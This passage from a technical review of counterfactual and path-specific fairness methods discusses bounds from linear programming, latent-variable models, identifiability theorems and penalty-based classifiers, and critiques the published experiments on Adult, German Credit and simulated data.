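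1. **Count the possible people.** S has no causes and so has 2 possible rules. W depends only on S and has 4, and A depends only on W and also has 4. Y depends on S, W and A, which can combine in 8 ways, so it has 2⁸ = 256 rules. That makes 2 × 4 × 4 × 256 = 8,192 combinations, each representing one type of person. The unknowns are the shares of these types in the population.
2. **Match the data.** Each type produces exactly one record of S, W, A and Y. There are 16 possible records, and each comes from 512 types. The shares of those 512 types must add up to the observed frequency of the record.
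3. **Select the people in question.** Keep only the types whose record agrees with the facts o.
4. **Calculate both outcomes for each type.** The witness W needs two values, one under s0 and one under s1. The test score A follows from the value of W under s1. The decision then receives s1, the value of W under s0, and the changed test score. For the baseline, every variable follows from s0.
5. **Find the extremes.** Each type contributes 1 if the change turns a refusal into an admission, −1 if it does the opposite and 0 otherwise. The effect is the sum of these contributions, weighted by the types' shares and divided by the share of people with the facts o. The program finds its minimum and maximum over all shares that match the data.

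One type of applicant illustrates the fourth step. She has s0, would take the course only under s1, and would score high only if she took it. Her actual record shows no course, a low score and a refusal. With the unfair paths changed, the university sees no course but a high score. If its rule for her is to admit anyone with a high score, she is admitted and contributes 1. If its rule requires both the course and a high score, it still refuses her and she contributes 0, because the course's direct effect on admission is on the fair path, which is left unchanged.

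Every causal model with this graph corresponds to some set of shares, and the program searches all such sets. The bounds are therefore tight, meaning that no method can narrow them without further data or assumptions. If the effect is identified and the program includes the assumptions that identify it, the upper and lower bounds are equal.

Given a threshold τ, the decision is fair if the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, and unfair if the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ. Otherwise, the data do not determine whether the decision is fair.

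### Why independent noise makes the problem harder

The program allows the rules to be related in any way, so there may be hidden confounders between any of the variables. But in a Markovian model, as Balke and Pearl explain, the response functions are independent of each other, so each needs only its own probabilities. The example then has 2 + 4 + 4 + 256 = 266 unknown probabilities instead of 8,192.

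The smaller problem is harder to solve exactly because the share of each type is now a product of four unknown probabilities, so neither the data constraints nor the effect is linear in those probabilities any more. Linear programs also require that any mixture of two permitted models is permitted, and independence breaks this requirement. Suppose everyone in one model would take the course and score high regardless of S, while nobody in the other would do either. Both models satisfy independence. But in an equal mixture of the two, those who would take the course are exactly those who would score high, so the two rules are no longer independent.

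*A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) also notes that knowing there is no confounding often leads to nonlinear constraints. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) treats bounding counterfactuals as polynomial optimisation, in which unknowns may be multiplied. One can also leave out the independence conditions. The bounds remain valid but are usually wider than necessary.

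The problem becomes linear again in some cases, such as when each product contains only one unknown factor. In the mathematics example without hidden confounders, only the shares of applicants who follow each of the four rules for choosing the course are unknown, and a linear program over these shares gives the exact range. Wu and colleagues recommend this shortcut. In a kite graph, only the witness variable needs a response-function variable, and with a hidden confounder, only the variables it affects need one.

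The shortcut does not always work for individuals. When an applicant's course and test score are both known, we do not know whether she would have taken the course under s1 or how she would then have scored. The effect contains the product of the probabilities of these two outcomes, so the problem is nonlinear even in this small graph.

The problem also becomes linear again if one variable is independent of the noise in all the others, because one can then use frequencies conditional on that variable. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) uses this step. The step would suit many fairness problems, since researchers often assume that sex has no hidden common cause with the other variables. The rules for W, A and Y would then have the same distribution among people with s0 and people with s1, and the example would have 4 × 4 × 256 = 4,096 unknowns.

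This assumption can narrow the bounds considerably. In the earlier example of the w graph, where S is independent of the noise in the decision, between 50% and 100% of the applicants refused under s0 would have been accepted under s1. If a hidden confounder may connect S and the noise, the range is 0% to 100%.

### Simulated decisions with a hidden confounder

Wu and colleagues first tested their program on simulated data with a hidden confounder that had 100 possible values. They set τ at 10 points, twice the threshold in the group's earlier papers. The facts o were a person's values of S, W and A.

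| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −45.5 points | 54.5 points | 15.1 points |
| 2 | −55.7 | 44.4 | −9.3 |
| 3 | −50.7 | 49.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | −46.0 | 54.0 | 5.5 |

All four intervals contain the true effect, which Wu and colleagues take as confirmation of their method. But each interval is exactly 100 points wide, and none of them can be used to judge whether the decisions are fair.

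The bounds are this wide because the records show only how the decision-maker responds to people in these groups under s0, the value they all have. The changed outcome depends on the response under s1, and a hidden confounder could make that response anything from accepting everyone in the group to accepting no one. If a share p of the group is accepted now, the effect therefore lies between −p and 1 − p. The bounds for the first group give no information beyond its acceptance rate of 45.5%.

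As in the bow graph, the interval always includes zero, so it cannot prove unfairness, however much data there is. It is also far too wide to fit between −10 and 10 points, and simple arithmetic guarantees that it contains the true effect. The test therefore shows that the program finds the correct extremes in this case, but not that they are useful.

The bounds can be tighter when the decision-maker is a computer program that an auditor can run. PC fairness is defined for such predictors, but in this simulation the hidden confounder affects the decision as it might affect a human committee's. A program's output depends only on its inputs, and an auditor can enter s1 and observe the output, so the 256 possible rules for Y reduce to one known rule. Only how the applicant's own attributes would have changed remains unknown, which leaves 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 types instead of 8,192. The gap between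 the bounds then cannot exceed the range of the program's outputs for the attributes the applicant might have had.

### Simulated decisions without a hidden confounder

In a second simulation, Wu and colleagues used the same four variables with independent noise so they could compare the new bounds with their earlier ones. The first row of the table shows the effect along the unfair paths for the whole population. The other rows show effects along all paths for people with a given profile.

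| Effect | True value | Earlier bounds | New bounds | Verdict at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair paths, everyone | 0.1793 | −0.2605 to 0.2656 | 0.1772 to 0.1836 | Unfair, previously undecided |
| All paths, group 1 | 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | Undecided |
| All paths, group 2 | −0.0557 | −0.4383 to −0.0212 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 | Fair, previously undecided |
| All paths, group 3 | 0.2318 | −0.1192 to 0.2979 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 | Unfair, previously undecided |
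| All paths, group 4 | 0.0800 | −0.2101 to 0.2070 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 | Undecided |

The interval for the path-specific effect shrank from 53 points to less than one. The earlier bounds assumed the most extreme test scores and course choices, while the new ones keep every frequency that the data determine. As in the mathematics example, only the joint distribution of an applicant's two possible course choices remains unknown, and in this simulation it hardly changes the effect.

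The earlier intervals for the four groups all have the same width, 41.7 points, which is the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates that any combination of W and A gives under s1. A person's own profile only moves the interval up or down. The new bounds also take into account how likely people with that profile are to have had other values, which narrows three of the four intervals.

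These results depend on independence, but the published linear program does not include that condition. Without it, the interval for the path-specific effect would be more than 100 points wide, so Wu and colleagues must have added the condition or used their shortcut. The contrast between the two simulations shows that most of the narrowing of the bounds comes from assuming no hidden confounding.

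### Eight groups in the Adult data

For a test on real data, Wu and colleagues again used the Adult dataset, selecting seven attributes and reducing each to two values. They divided people into eight groups by age, education and marital status, and computed bounds on the effect of sex on the chance of a high income.

| Group | Earlier bounds | New bounds | Verdict at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
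| 0 | 5.4 to 29.5 points | 15.0 to 19.4 points | Unfair, previously undecided |
| 1 | −13.1 to 10.9 | −13.1 to 10.9 | Undecided |
| 2 | 18.8 to 32.1 | 25.1 to 28.9 | Unfair |
| 3 | −3.6 to 9.8 | −3.6 to 9.8 | Fair |
| 4 | 16.8 to 52.9 | 44.2 to 52.9 | Unfair |
| 5 | −16.3 to 19.8 | −7.3 to 19.8 | Undecided |
| 6 | 12.9 to 46.9 | 39.4 to 46.9 | Unfair |
| 7 | −18.1 to 15.9 | 0.1 to 15.9 | Undecided |

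The new bounds classify five of the eight groups, four as unfair and one as fair. The earlier bounds had already classified four of these, so the result changed only for group 0. The average width of the intervals fell from 27 to 13 points, which helps an analyst who wants to know the size of an effect. In group 4, for example, the earlier bounds placed the effect between 17 and 53 points, and the new ones place it between 44 and 53.

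The one verdict of "fair" depends on the threshold. With the 5-point threshold the researchers had used before, the interval for group 3 would extend beyond the limit, and the data would determine the verdict for only four groups.

The Adult test covered the effect along all paths, so it did not separate fair from unfair influence. The second simulation separated them only for the whole population. Wu and colleagues tested the full path-specific counterfactual effect, which their paper introduced, only in the simulation with a hidden confounder, where the result was inconclusive.

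### Limits and reviews

The method takes the causal graph as given. In earlier papers, the group had learned the graph for the Adult dataset from the data with the PC algorithm, which places arrows by testing which variables are independent of each other. If the algorithm omits or reverses an arrow, the bounds are computed for the wrong model, and the error can't be detected from their width.

Every variable must also have a limited number of values, and the number of rules grows very fast as causes or values are added. With a fourth binary cause, the 256 rules for the decision become 65,536, and with a fifth about 4.3 billion. If three causes had three values each instead of two, the decision would have 2²⁷ rules, about 134 million. Reducing age or education to two values keeps the program small, but it treats a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old as alike if both fall on the same side of the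 cut-off.

The bounds also don't account for sampling error, because the program treats the observed frequencies as exact. The upper bound for group 3 in the Adult data was 9.76 points, 0.24 below the threshold. Even among 10,000 people, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points, about twice that margin. The interval for the path-specific effect in the second simulation was 0.64 points wide, so with a sample of 10,000 the uncertainty from sampling could exceed the uncertainty from identification. Confidence intervals for the bounds would show the sampling uncertainty, but Wu and colleagues give only the bounds.

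All three anonymous reviewers of the paper noted that the method requires variables with a limited number of values. One called it "severely limited" for this reason, though still an important contribution. Another considered the definition rather trivial, pointed out that linear programming was already a known way to bound effects, and doubted the practical impact. This reviewer thought that PC fairness has all the difficulties of path-based counterfactuals and more, even when experimental data are available.

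The same reviewer objected that the paper's definition of a path-specific effect is not mathematically sound because it never defines what it means to intervene along a path. The published definition still uses that phrase. However, the linear program specifies which values of S and the witness variables to use in each equation, and this determines the effect, so the objection is more about the presentation than the method.

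NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2019, described the framework in its summary of the reviews as an important addition whose limitations could reduce its practical impact. It also supported a request to change the abbreviation "PC", which readers could confuse with the PC algorithm, but Wu and colleagues kept the name.

One reviewer asked how to use the bounds to train a fair decision program without a severe loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues left this for future work but suggested adjusting a classifier's outputs, as their earlier correction did. For each candidate adjustment, an inner optimisation would find the largest unfair effect compatible with the data. An outer one would choose the adjustment that keeps both this worst case and the number of errors low.

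## What latent-variable methods assume: work since 2019

Chiappa and Gillam acknowledged in 2018 that a hidden confounder can prevent identification, but added that the distributions involving it "could be learned by maximizing the model likelihood", for example with methods that include the confounder in the model as a latent variable. Wu and colleagues replied in 2019 that this cannot work for an unidentified effect, because two models can have the same likelihood but different effects.

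The reply is correct as long as the researcher allows both models. A researcher who knows enough about the form of the equations may be left with only one model that fits, and maximum likelihood will find it. But PSCF-VAE uses neural networks, which can represent almost any equation. This makes the method widely applicable, but it also leaves more models to choose from. In their survey *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) warn that the observed data may not identify the latent variables, in which case estimates can remain biased.

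### Three latent models of the same applicants

Neither side of the dispute worked through a case, but the example of the mathematics course and the entrance test can serve as one. Even without a hidden confounder, its data are consistent with an unfair-path effect anywhere from −5.4 to 3.6 points. The effect depends on q, the unknown share of applicants who would take the course under s1 but not under s0.

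A latent variable H stands for everything besides S that affects the choice of course. H is independent of S and spread evenly between 0 and 1, like a percentile. In the data, 40% of applicants with s0 and 70% of those with s1 take the course. The following three models all reproduce these figures.

| Model | Takes the course under s0 | Takes the course under s1 | q | Effect of the unfair path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
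| Same order | H below 0.4 | H below 0.7 | 0.30 | 3.6 points |
| H has no influence | 40%, at random | 70%, at random | 0.42 | 0 |
| Reversed order | H below 0.4 | H above 0.3 | 0.60 | −5.4 points |

The first model assumes monotonicity, so applicants keep the same rank in their inclination to take the course under s0 and s1. The second assumes that a person's choices under s0 and s1 are independent. The third assumes that the applicants most inclined to take the course under s0 are the least inclined under s1.

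The choice of model also affects individual corrections. With s0 as the baseline, PSCF still counts the course in favour of applicants with s1 who took it, but replaces their test score with the one they would have had under s0. That score depends on whether they would still have taken the course under s0. The share who would have is 57% in the first model, 40% in the second and 14% in the third. The correction lowers these applicants' average chance of admission from 76% to 58%, 51% and 40% respectively.

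PSCF-VAE's independence penalty does not help to choose between the three models. It only measures how much the inferred values of H differ between the two groups, and it is zero in all three models. In the first model, applicants with s0 who took the course have inferred values between 0 and 0.4, the other applicants with s0 have values between 0.4 and 1, and together they cover the whole range evenly. The same is true of applicants with s1, and of both groups in the third model. In the second model, a person's record carries no information about H, so everyone has the same inferred distribution. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, also give a counterexample to the claim that independence between the noise and the causes is enough to determine counterfactuals.

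The rest of the training objective can favour the second model. PSCF-VAE maximises the log-likelihood minus a term for the error in the encoder's approximation. If H has no influence, this error is zero, because the encoder can assign the same normal distribution to everyone, and no other model with the same likelihood can score higher. Perfect training could therefore end with an estimated effect of zero, whatever the true effect is.

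In practice, training does not always end this way. In Chiappa and Gillam's Berkeley test, the latent variable kept most of the information about the department. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, describe uninformative latent variables as a known problem and change their training objective to discourage them. In the example, that change would disfavor the second model but would not help in choosing between the first and the third.

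### When the data determine a counterfactual

Numerical variables can have the same ambiguity. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) give an example in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*. T is a fair coin flip, and U is a noise term spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both of their models, Y = U if T is 1. If T is 0, Y is U − 1 in the first model and −U in the second, so both models spread Y evenly between −1 and 0. A person with T = 0 and Y = −0.2 has a U of 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, so with T = 1 her Y would have been 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the model.

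In the first model, Y rises with U for both values of T, whereas in the second it rises for one value and falls for the other. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that excluding such reversals is enough to determine the counterfactual, a result they credit to earlier work by Lu and colleagues. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The noise is a single number and is independent of the variable's causes.
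- The variable always rises with the noise, whatever the values of the causes, or always falls with it.
- The variable is continuous, and its equation is smooth.

Under these conditions, a person's rank among people with the same causes reveals her noise term, which stays the same when the sensitive attribute changes. A woman who scored higher than 80% of women would, had she been a man, have scored higher than 80% of men, and we can find that score in the data. If every mediator meets the conditions, the data determine each person's mediators under both values of the attribute, so the path-specific effect can be computed even in the w graph and the kite graph.

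Additive noise meets the conditions, and so does noise multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the causes. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah treat both as special cases of bijective (invertible) equations. With the causes fixed, each value of the noise in such an equation gives a different value of the variable, so one can calculate the noise from the record.

Yes-or-no variables rarely fit this description. An invertible equation for the course would need a noise term with exactly two values. Their probabilities would have to be 40% and 60% to match the applicants with s0, but 70% and 30% to match those with s1, so the noise would depend on S. A researcher can still assume that applicants keep their order, as in the first model above, but this is the monotonicity assumption again, which the data support no better than the alternatives. Marital status and occupation, which PSCF-VAE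 corrected in the Adult data, do not even have a natural order.

PSCF-VAE also departs from the theorem by using latent variables with several dimensions, ten each in Chiappa's 2019 experiments on the Adult dataset. Suppose that two independent standard normal variables, H₁ and H₂, may affect a test score. Men's scores are 70 + 10H₁. Women's scores are 60 + 10H₁ in one model and 60 + 10H₂ in another. Both models give the same distribution of scores for each sex. But a woman who scored 70 would have scored 80 as a man under the first model, while under the second her score gives no information about H₁, so her expected score as a man is 70.

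Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove a general version of this. Rotating a normally distributed latent space for some values of the causes leaves the data unchanged but usually changes the counterfactuals. This holds even when the graph is known and there is no hidden confounder. They conclude that models with multi-dimensional noise need further assumptions about the form of the equations.

For invertible equations, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah also prove two theorems that allow a hidden confounder. One requires an instrument that strongly influences the cause under study and has at least as many values as that cause. The other requires a recorded variable that accounts for all the dependence between the cause and the noise. Such instruments and variables are hard to find in discrimination cases. An instrument for department choice at Berkeley would have to affect admission only through the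 department. Sex meets this requirement only if the committees did not discriminate directly, which is the point in dispute.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest measuring how much counterfactual estimates can vary among models that fit the data equally well. They train one model in the usual way, then train a second to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactuals as different as possible from the first's. In a test case that met the theorem's conditions, the fit worsened as soon as they encouraged the counterfactuals to differ. In a case with two-dimensional noise, the fit stayed good until the two models' counterfactuals differed about as much as the true counterfactuals differed from the actual outcomes. The first model's estimates there could therefore be, at worst, about as wrong as assuming that the change had no effect.

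This check resembles the bounds of Wu and colleagues, and it also works for continuous variables. It is less conclusive, though, because training may fail to find a rival model that exists.

### What the successors changed

Pfohl and colleagues applied the approach to the records of 129,633 Stanford patients to predict, on the night of admission, who would die in hospital and who would stay for a week or longer. A single latent variable, possibly with many dimensions, represents everything about a patient besides the sensitive attribute. Like Chiappa, they encouraged this variable to be independent of that attribute. Their fairness standard requires the same prediction for a patient and her counterfactual version whenever both have the same outcome, and it does not distinguish between paths.

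To enforce this, they generated counterfactual patients with a variational autoencoder and penalised differences between the two predictions. With race as the sensitive attribute, the squared difference for long stays fell by a factor of about 1,000. They measured accuracy as the probability that a patient with the outcome receives a higher predicted risk than one without it. With the method, accuracy fell from 85% to about 84% for long stays. For deaths, it fell from 89% to 80% under the strictest penalties.

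The counterfactual patients in the evaluation also came from the autoencoder, so the result shows only that the predictor is fair if the autoencoder is right. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, without identification, such a criterion is "only well-defined in the context of the generative model", and that a predictor that meets it may still be unfair. Wu and colleagues raised the same point that year.

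Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, object instead to that model's penalty, which removes everything correlated with the sensitive attribute from the latent variable, including what the attribute did not cause. If the women in a dataset happen to be younger than the men, for example, the penalty also removes information about age, although a woman's birth year would be the same if she were a man. Their method, DCEVAE, uses two latent variables. The one for attributes that the sensitive attribute affects must be independent of the sensitive attribute, while the one for the remaining attributes may be correlated with it. The objection applies less to PSCF-VAE, which has latent variables only for the attributes it corrects.

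Kim and colleagues prove that DCEVAE gives the correct counterfactual effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the observed and latent variables. The proof assumes this recovery, which is the difficult part. In the course choice example, the data contain only S and W, so they cannot distinguish the three models, which give the same distribution of S and W but relate H to them differently.

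In online shopping, even the mediators are unobserved. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the example of race, which can affect recommendations through a customer's cultural background or through offensive stereotypes. They consider the cultural influence fair, for example when it leads a system to recommend chopsticks to East Asian customers. Their model therefore divides a customer's tastes into a fair and an unfair latent mediator. To separate the two, they use customers' reports of recommendations they found unfair, but these reports are missing for most customers.

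Zhu and colleagues measure bias conditional only on the sensitive attribute and on features that it does not affect. This avoids the conflict in the w graph, and if the two mediators were observed, standard mediation assumptions would identify the effect. It remains uncertain whether the model has found the right mediators. If few customers report a stereotyped recommendation, the model may classify the stereotype as a fair taste. They tested the method on real and semi-simulated data.

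Other researchers have tried to do without a given causal graph. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, show how a wrong graph can hide unfairness. In their example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. An analyst might reverse the last arrow and treat the car as a cause of salary that race does not affect. A predictor with weights of 0.5 on education, 0.5 on the car and −0.5 on race would then appear fair, because race's effect through education cancels its direct effect. In the true model, race also affects the car, so changing race shifts the prediction by 0.5.

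Their own method instead makes another strong assumption, that the relationship between the outcome and its direct causes is the same in every group. If employers paid equally qualified people differently because of race, the relationship between salary and education would differ between groups, so the assumption allows for little direct discrimination.

More recent methods apply the fairness requirement to predictions. Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, argue that earlier penalties were only proxies for counterfactual fairness, and they add one that enforces the definition itself. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) starts with the most accurate predictor, ignoring fairness. It averages the predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records, weighted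 by the size of each group. If the groups are equally large and the two predictions are 10 and 16, the final prediction is 13 whichever record is the actual one. The paper proves that, given the true counterfactuals, no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate, but it calls access to them an "unavoidable challenge".

### Tests against known counterfactuals

Researchers can check a counterfactual estimate against the truth only in a simulation or a system they can rerun. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah used a simulator of video streaming, in which network capacity and the chosen video quality determine download speed, and estimated what the speed would have been at a different quality. They compared their method with a standard simulator that assumes quality has no effect on speed. Their method had 4% of this baseline's squared error when quality levels were chosen at random, and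 about 10% when they used an instrument or a variable that explained the confounding. These are good results, but the task suits the theory because more capacity always means a higher speed, and nobody has comparable grounds for saying that an applicant would keep her rank if her sex were different.

In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness method with true counterfactuals. Conformal prediction gives a range of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An ordinary range can shift when the sensitive attribute changes. To prevent this, they score how poorly each possible outcome fits the person's actual record and each counterfactual one, then combine the scores, for example by averaging them. The range stays the same because the calculation uses the same records whichever of them is the actual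 one. Their proof assumes invertible equations and a latent variable independent of the sensitive attribute.

The table shows their results for two numerical outcomes, using the average of the scores. The difference between the ranges is the fraction of their combined length that does not overlap.

| Data and method | Average length of the range | Difference between actual and counterfactual ranges |
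|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, ordinary method | 2.03 | 71% |
| Simulated data, fair method | 2.97 | 0% |
| Simulated data, fair method, noisy counterfactuals | 3.02 | 12% |
| Law students, ordinary method | 2.85 | 41% |
| Law students, fair method | 3.11 | 0% |
| Law students, fair method, noisy counterfactuals | 3.11 | 3% |

With true counterfactuals, the zero follows from the proof, so the informative result is how much longer the ranges became. They grew by 46% in the simulation but by only 9% for the law students, whose first-year grades were the outcome. The paper presents both sets of counterfactuals as true, but those for the law students came from equations fitted to the data, so the zero in their row means fairness according to those equations.

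The noisy tests are also milder than they look, because Guldogan and colleagues added random errors to the latent variables but left the equations themselves correct. In the course example, this would correspond to measuring H imprecisely when the first model is true. It would not show what happens if the third model is true, which the data cannot rule out. Guldogan and colleagues leave an extension to path-specific fairness for future work.

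## Limiting the share of people treated differently: work since 2020

It may be possible to limit how many applicants would have received a different decision, even if nobody can identify them. FIO does not do this, because it limits only the average effect. Suppose a program accepts half of all applicants when the sensitive attribute has its baseline value, and also half when the attribute changes along the unfair paths. The average effect is zero, but the attribute could change the decision for any share of applicants, from none (if the program accepts the same people in both cases) to all (if it accepts exactly those it would otherwise have rejected).

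Chikahara and colleagues (AISTATS 2021) call this share the probability of individual unfairness. It is the probability that a person's baseline decision would be different if the unfair paths were changed. If it is zero, the decision satisfies PC fairness for every possible profile, because changing the unfair paths then changes no one's decision.

Let p₀ be the acceptance rate at baseline, p₁ the rate with the unfair paths changed, and k the share of people accepted in both cases. Then a share p₀ − k is accepted only at baseline and a share p₁ − k only after the change, so the share treated differently is p₀ + p₁ − 2k. As in the w graph, an experiment can measure p₀ and p₁ but not k. With rates of 0.4 and 0.7, k can range from 0.1 to 0.4, so the share treated differently lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

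### A penalty based on two acceptance rates

The share of people treated differently is unknown, but Chikahara and colleagues found an upper bound on it that depends only on p₀ and p₁. They train an ordinary classifier with a penalty based on this bound. In their simulated hiring data, women are the baseline and only the path through physical strength is fair.

1. Fit models that predict an applicant's sex from the other attributes.
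2. Estimate p₀ from the classifier's decisions about women. Each woman counts in inverse proportion to the probability that someone with her qualifications is a woman.
3. Estimate p₁ from the decisions about men. Their weights also make their physical strength match women's, because strength lies on a fair path and has to stay at baseline.
4. Calculate how often the two decisions would differ if they were independent of each other: D = p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁).
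5. Adjust the classifier to reduce its prediction errors plus λ × D, where λ is a chosen weight, and repeat from step 2.

The true share treated differently is never more than 2D. If p₀ + p₁ is at most 1, the share is largest when nobody is accepted in both cases, and it then equals p₀ + p₁. Subtracting this from 2D leaves p₀ + p₁ − 4p₀p₁, which equals (p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)² + (p₀ − p₁)² and cannot be negative when p₀ + p₁ is at most 1. If p₀ + p₁ is greater than 1, the same argument works with rejections in place of acceptances.

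Estimating the two rates requires no witness variable and no hidden confounder, the same conditions FIO needs for the average effect. The method's main advantage over PSCF is that it assumes nothing about the form of the equations.

### How the penalty changes decisions

The bound is a weak guide to the true share at most acceptance rates.

| p₀ | p₁ | Possible share treated differently | Bound 2D |
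|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the second row the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. In the third it is almost twice the true maximum. Chikahara and colleagues call their bound tight because a general result from the optimisation literature would have given a factor of 200 instead of 2. But the exact maximum, the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁, is just as easy to compute and is equivalent to a formula in their appendix. However, D is smooth, which suits the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

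Using the exact maximum would not solve the larger problem that two acceptance rates contain very little information about individuals. To guarantee from the rates alone that at most 5% of people are treated differently, the average of the two rates must be at most 2.5% or at least 97.5%. If 2D is used as the guarantee and the rates are equal, the 2.5% limit falls to about 1.3%. As λ grows, the penalty therefore drives both rates toward 0 or both toward 1. Chikahara and colleagues present this as the reason their method is fair to individuals, since each person then gets the same decision in both cases. But everyone also gets the same decision as everyone else, which fairness does not require. A classifier that ignores sex and everything sex influences treats nobody differently, yet if it accepts half of the applicants, the bound is 1.

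The penalty can even fall when the average effect grows. Suppose p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.3, so D is 0.38. If the classifier lowers p₀ to 0.1 and leaves p₁ alone, D falls to 0.34, but the gap between the rates doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. At least 20% of people are now treated differently, whereas before it could have been only 10%.

The choice of baseline creates another problem in the hiring example. Sex and qualifications are unrelated there, so p₀ is the share of women hired. Both p₀ and p₁ are computed with physical strength held at women's level. A classifier could therefore hire no women, hire men for their greater strength, and still count as perfectly fair by this measure, because both rates would be zero.

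### Accuracy in hiring, credit and income data

Chikahara and colleagues compared their method with FIO, PSCF, an unconstrained classifier, and a classifier that leaves out sex and every other variable on an unfair path. The table gives accuracy on test data. They used logistic regression for the simulated data and neural networks for the other data, and did not combine PSCF with logistic regression.

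| Method | Simulated hiring | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.8% | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| FIO | 83.4% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Penalty on D | 78.2% | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| PSCF | – | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Variables left out | 76.1% | 73.0% | 74.7% |

Chikahara and colleagues conclude that the method makes predictions fair for individuals with a slight loss of accuracy. On Adult, it lowers accuracy by 8 points, to about what one gets by predicting a low income for everyone. That prediction is right for about 75% of the people without missing entries, and they used 44,871 of the 48,842 records. Their logistic regression also reached exactly 75.2%. The penalty probably drove both rates to zero, as the formula implies it should when λ is large. The method would then be fair on Adult only because it makes the same prediction for nearly everyone.

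The German Credit results are also weak evidence. The test set had 100 people, so the difference in accuracy between the penalty method and PSCF is one correct prediction. In addition, the dataset's variable for sex is miscoded.

The simulation is more informative. With a neural network, penalising D left 5.0% of applicants treated differently. When Chikahara and colleagues penalised the true share instead, the figure was 2.6%. They take the small difference as support for their bound. FIO brought the average effect close to zero, but the share treated differently stayed well above zero.

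It is less clear how the penalty method reached 78% accuracy. A rough calculation from the published equations gives hiring rates of 58% for men and 31% for women, so a classifier that rejected everyone would be only about 53% accurate. To reach 78%, the classifier must have hired at least a quarter of the applicants. Yet Chikahara and colleagues report that the bound was close to zero, which requires p₀, the share of women hired, to be close to 0 or 1. Hiring nearly every woman would limit accuracy to about 72%, so either nearly everyone the classifier hired was a man, or the true bound was not close to zero. The paper does not report hiring rates by sex, which would show which is true.

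The comparison with PSCF is also flawed because the published measure of unfairness is computed differently for PSCF than for the other methods. For the others, it compares a person's decisions with and without the change along the unfair paths. For PSCF, it compares the method's prediction with the one the same procedure would make if it knew the true equations, so it measures errors in the learned model, which may or may not be related to sex. In a second simulation with additive noise, the penalty method and PSCF both reached 72.5% accuracy, against 80.0% without a constraint, and both treated few people differently.

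Chikahara and colleagues also extended the penalty to some cases with a hidden confounder, where only a range is known for each rate. The extended penalty combines the ends of the two ranges so that twice its value is still an upper bound on the share of people treated differently. In a simulation, a model trained with the extended penalty was 95.7% accurate, compared with 93.8% for PSCF and 94.0% for leaving out variables. It also treated fewer people differently than a model trained with the original penalty. But only the direct path was unfair in this simulation, and both PSCF and leaving out sex completely removed the effect along that path.

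### Harm along direct and indirect paths

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment helps patients on average but makes some of them worse off. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study the share of people harmed through each path from a treatment to an outcome. They distinguish harm, which concerns whether an intervention makes the same individual worse off, from fairness, which they say concerns disparities between groups that stem from a protected attribute. This distinction fits research on average disparities better than it fits the probability of individual unfairness, which also compares two outcomes for the same person. Harm still differs from that probability because it includes only changes for the worse, while Chikahara and colleagues count changes in either direction.

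For a treatment that takes the value 1 or 0 and a mediator M, Yan and colleagues define three shares:

Direct harm = P(Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)))

Indirect harm = P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)))

Total harm = P(Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0)))

If the treatment is a drug, M is its toxicity and Y is the patient's health, direct harm is the share of patients whom the drug would harm even if toxicity stayed at the level it would have without the drug. Indirect harm is the share whom the change in toxicity makes worse off.

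The direct and indirect shares do not add up to the total. Yan and colleagues show this with two groups of equal size.

| | Y(0, M(0)) | Y(1, M(0)) | Y(1, M(1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct path harms the first group and the indirect path harms the second, so each path harms half of the population. Total harm is zero because no one's outcome changes overall. The average direct and indirect effects are also zero. If the treatment were a sensitive attribute and only the direct path were unfair, FIO would make no correction, although changing the attribute along that path would reverse every decision.

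### Makarov bounds

Under the usual mediation assumptions, the data determine how each of these outcomes is distributed but not which outcomes belong to the same person. Yan and colleagues therefore use Makarov bounds, named after G. D. Makarov, who published work on the underlying mathematical problem in 1982. Let F₁(t) be the share of people whose outcome is at or below a threshold t with the change, and F₀(t) the share without it. The bounds on the share harmed are

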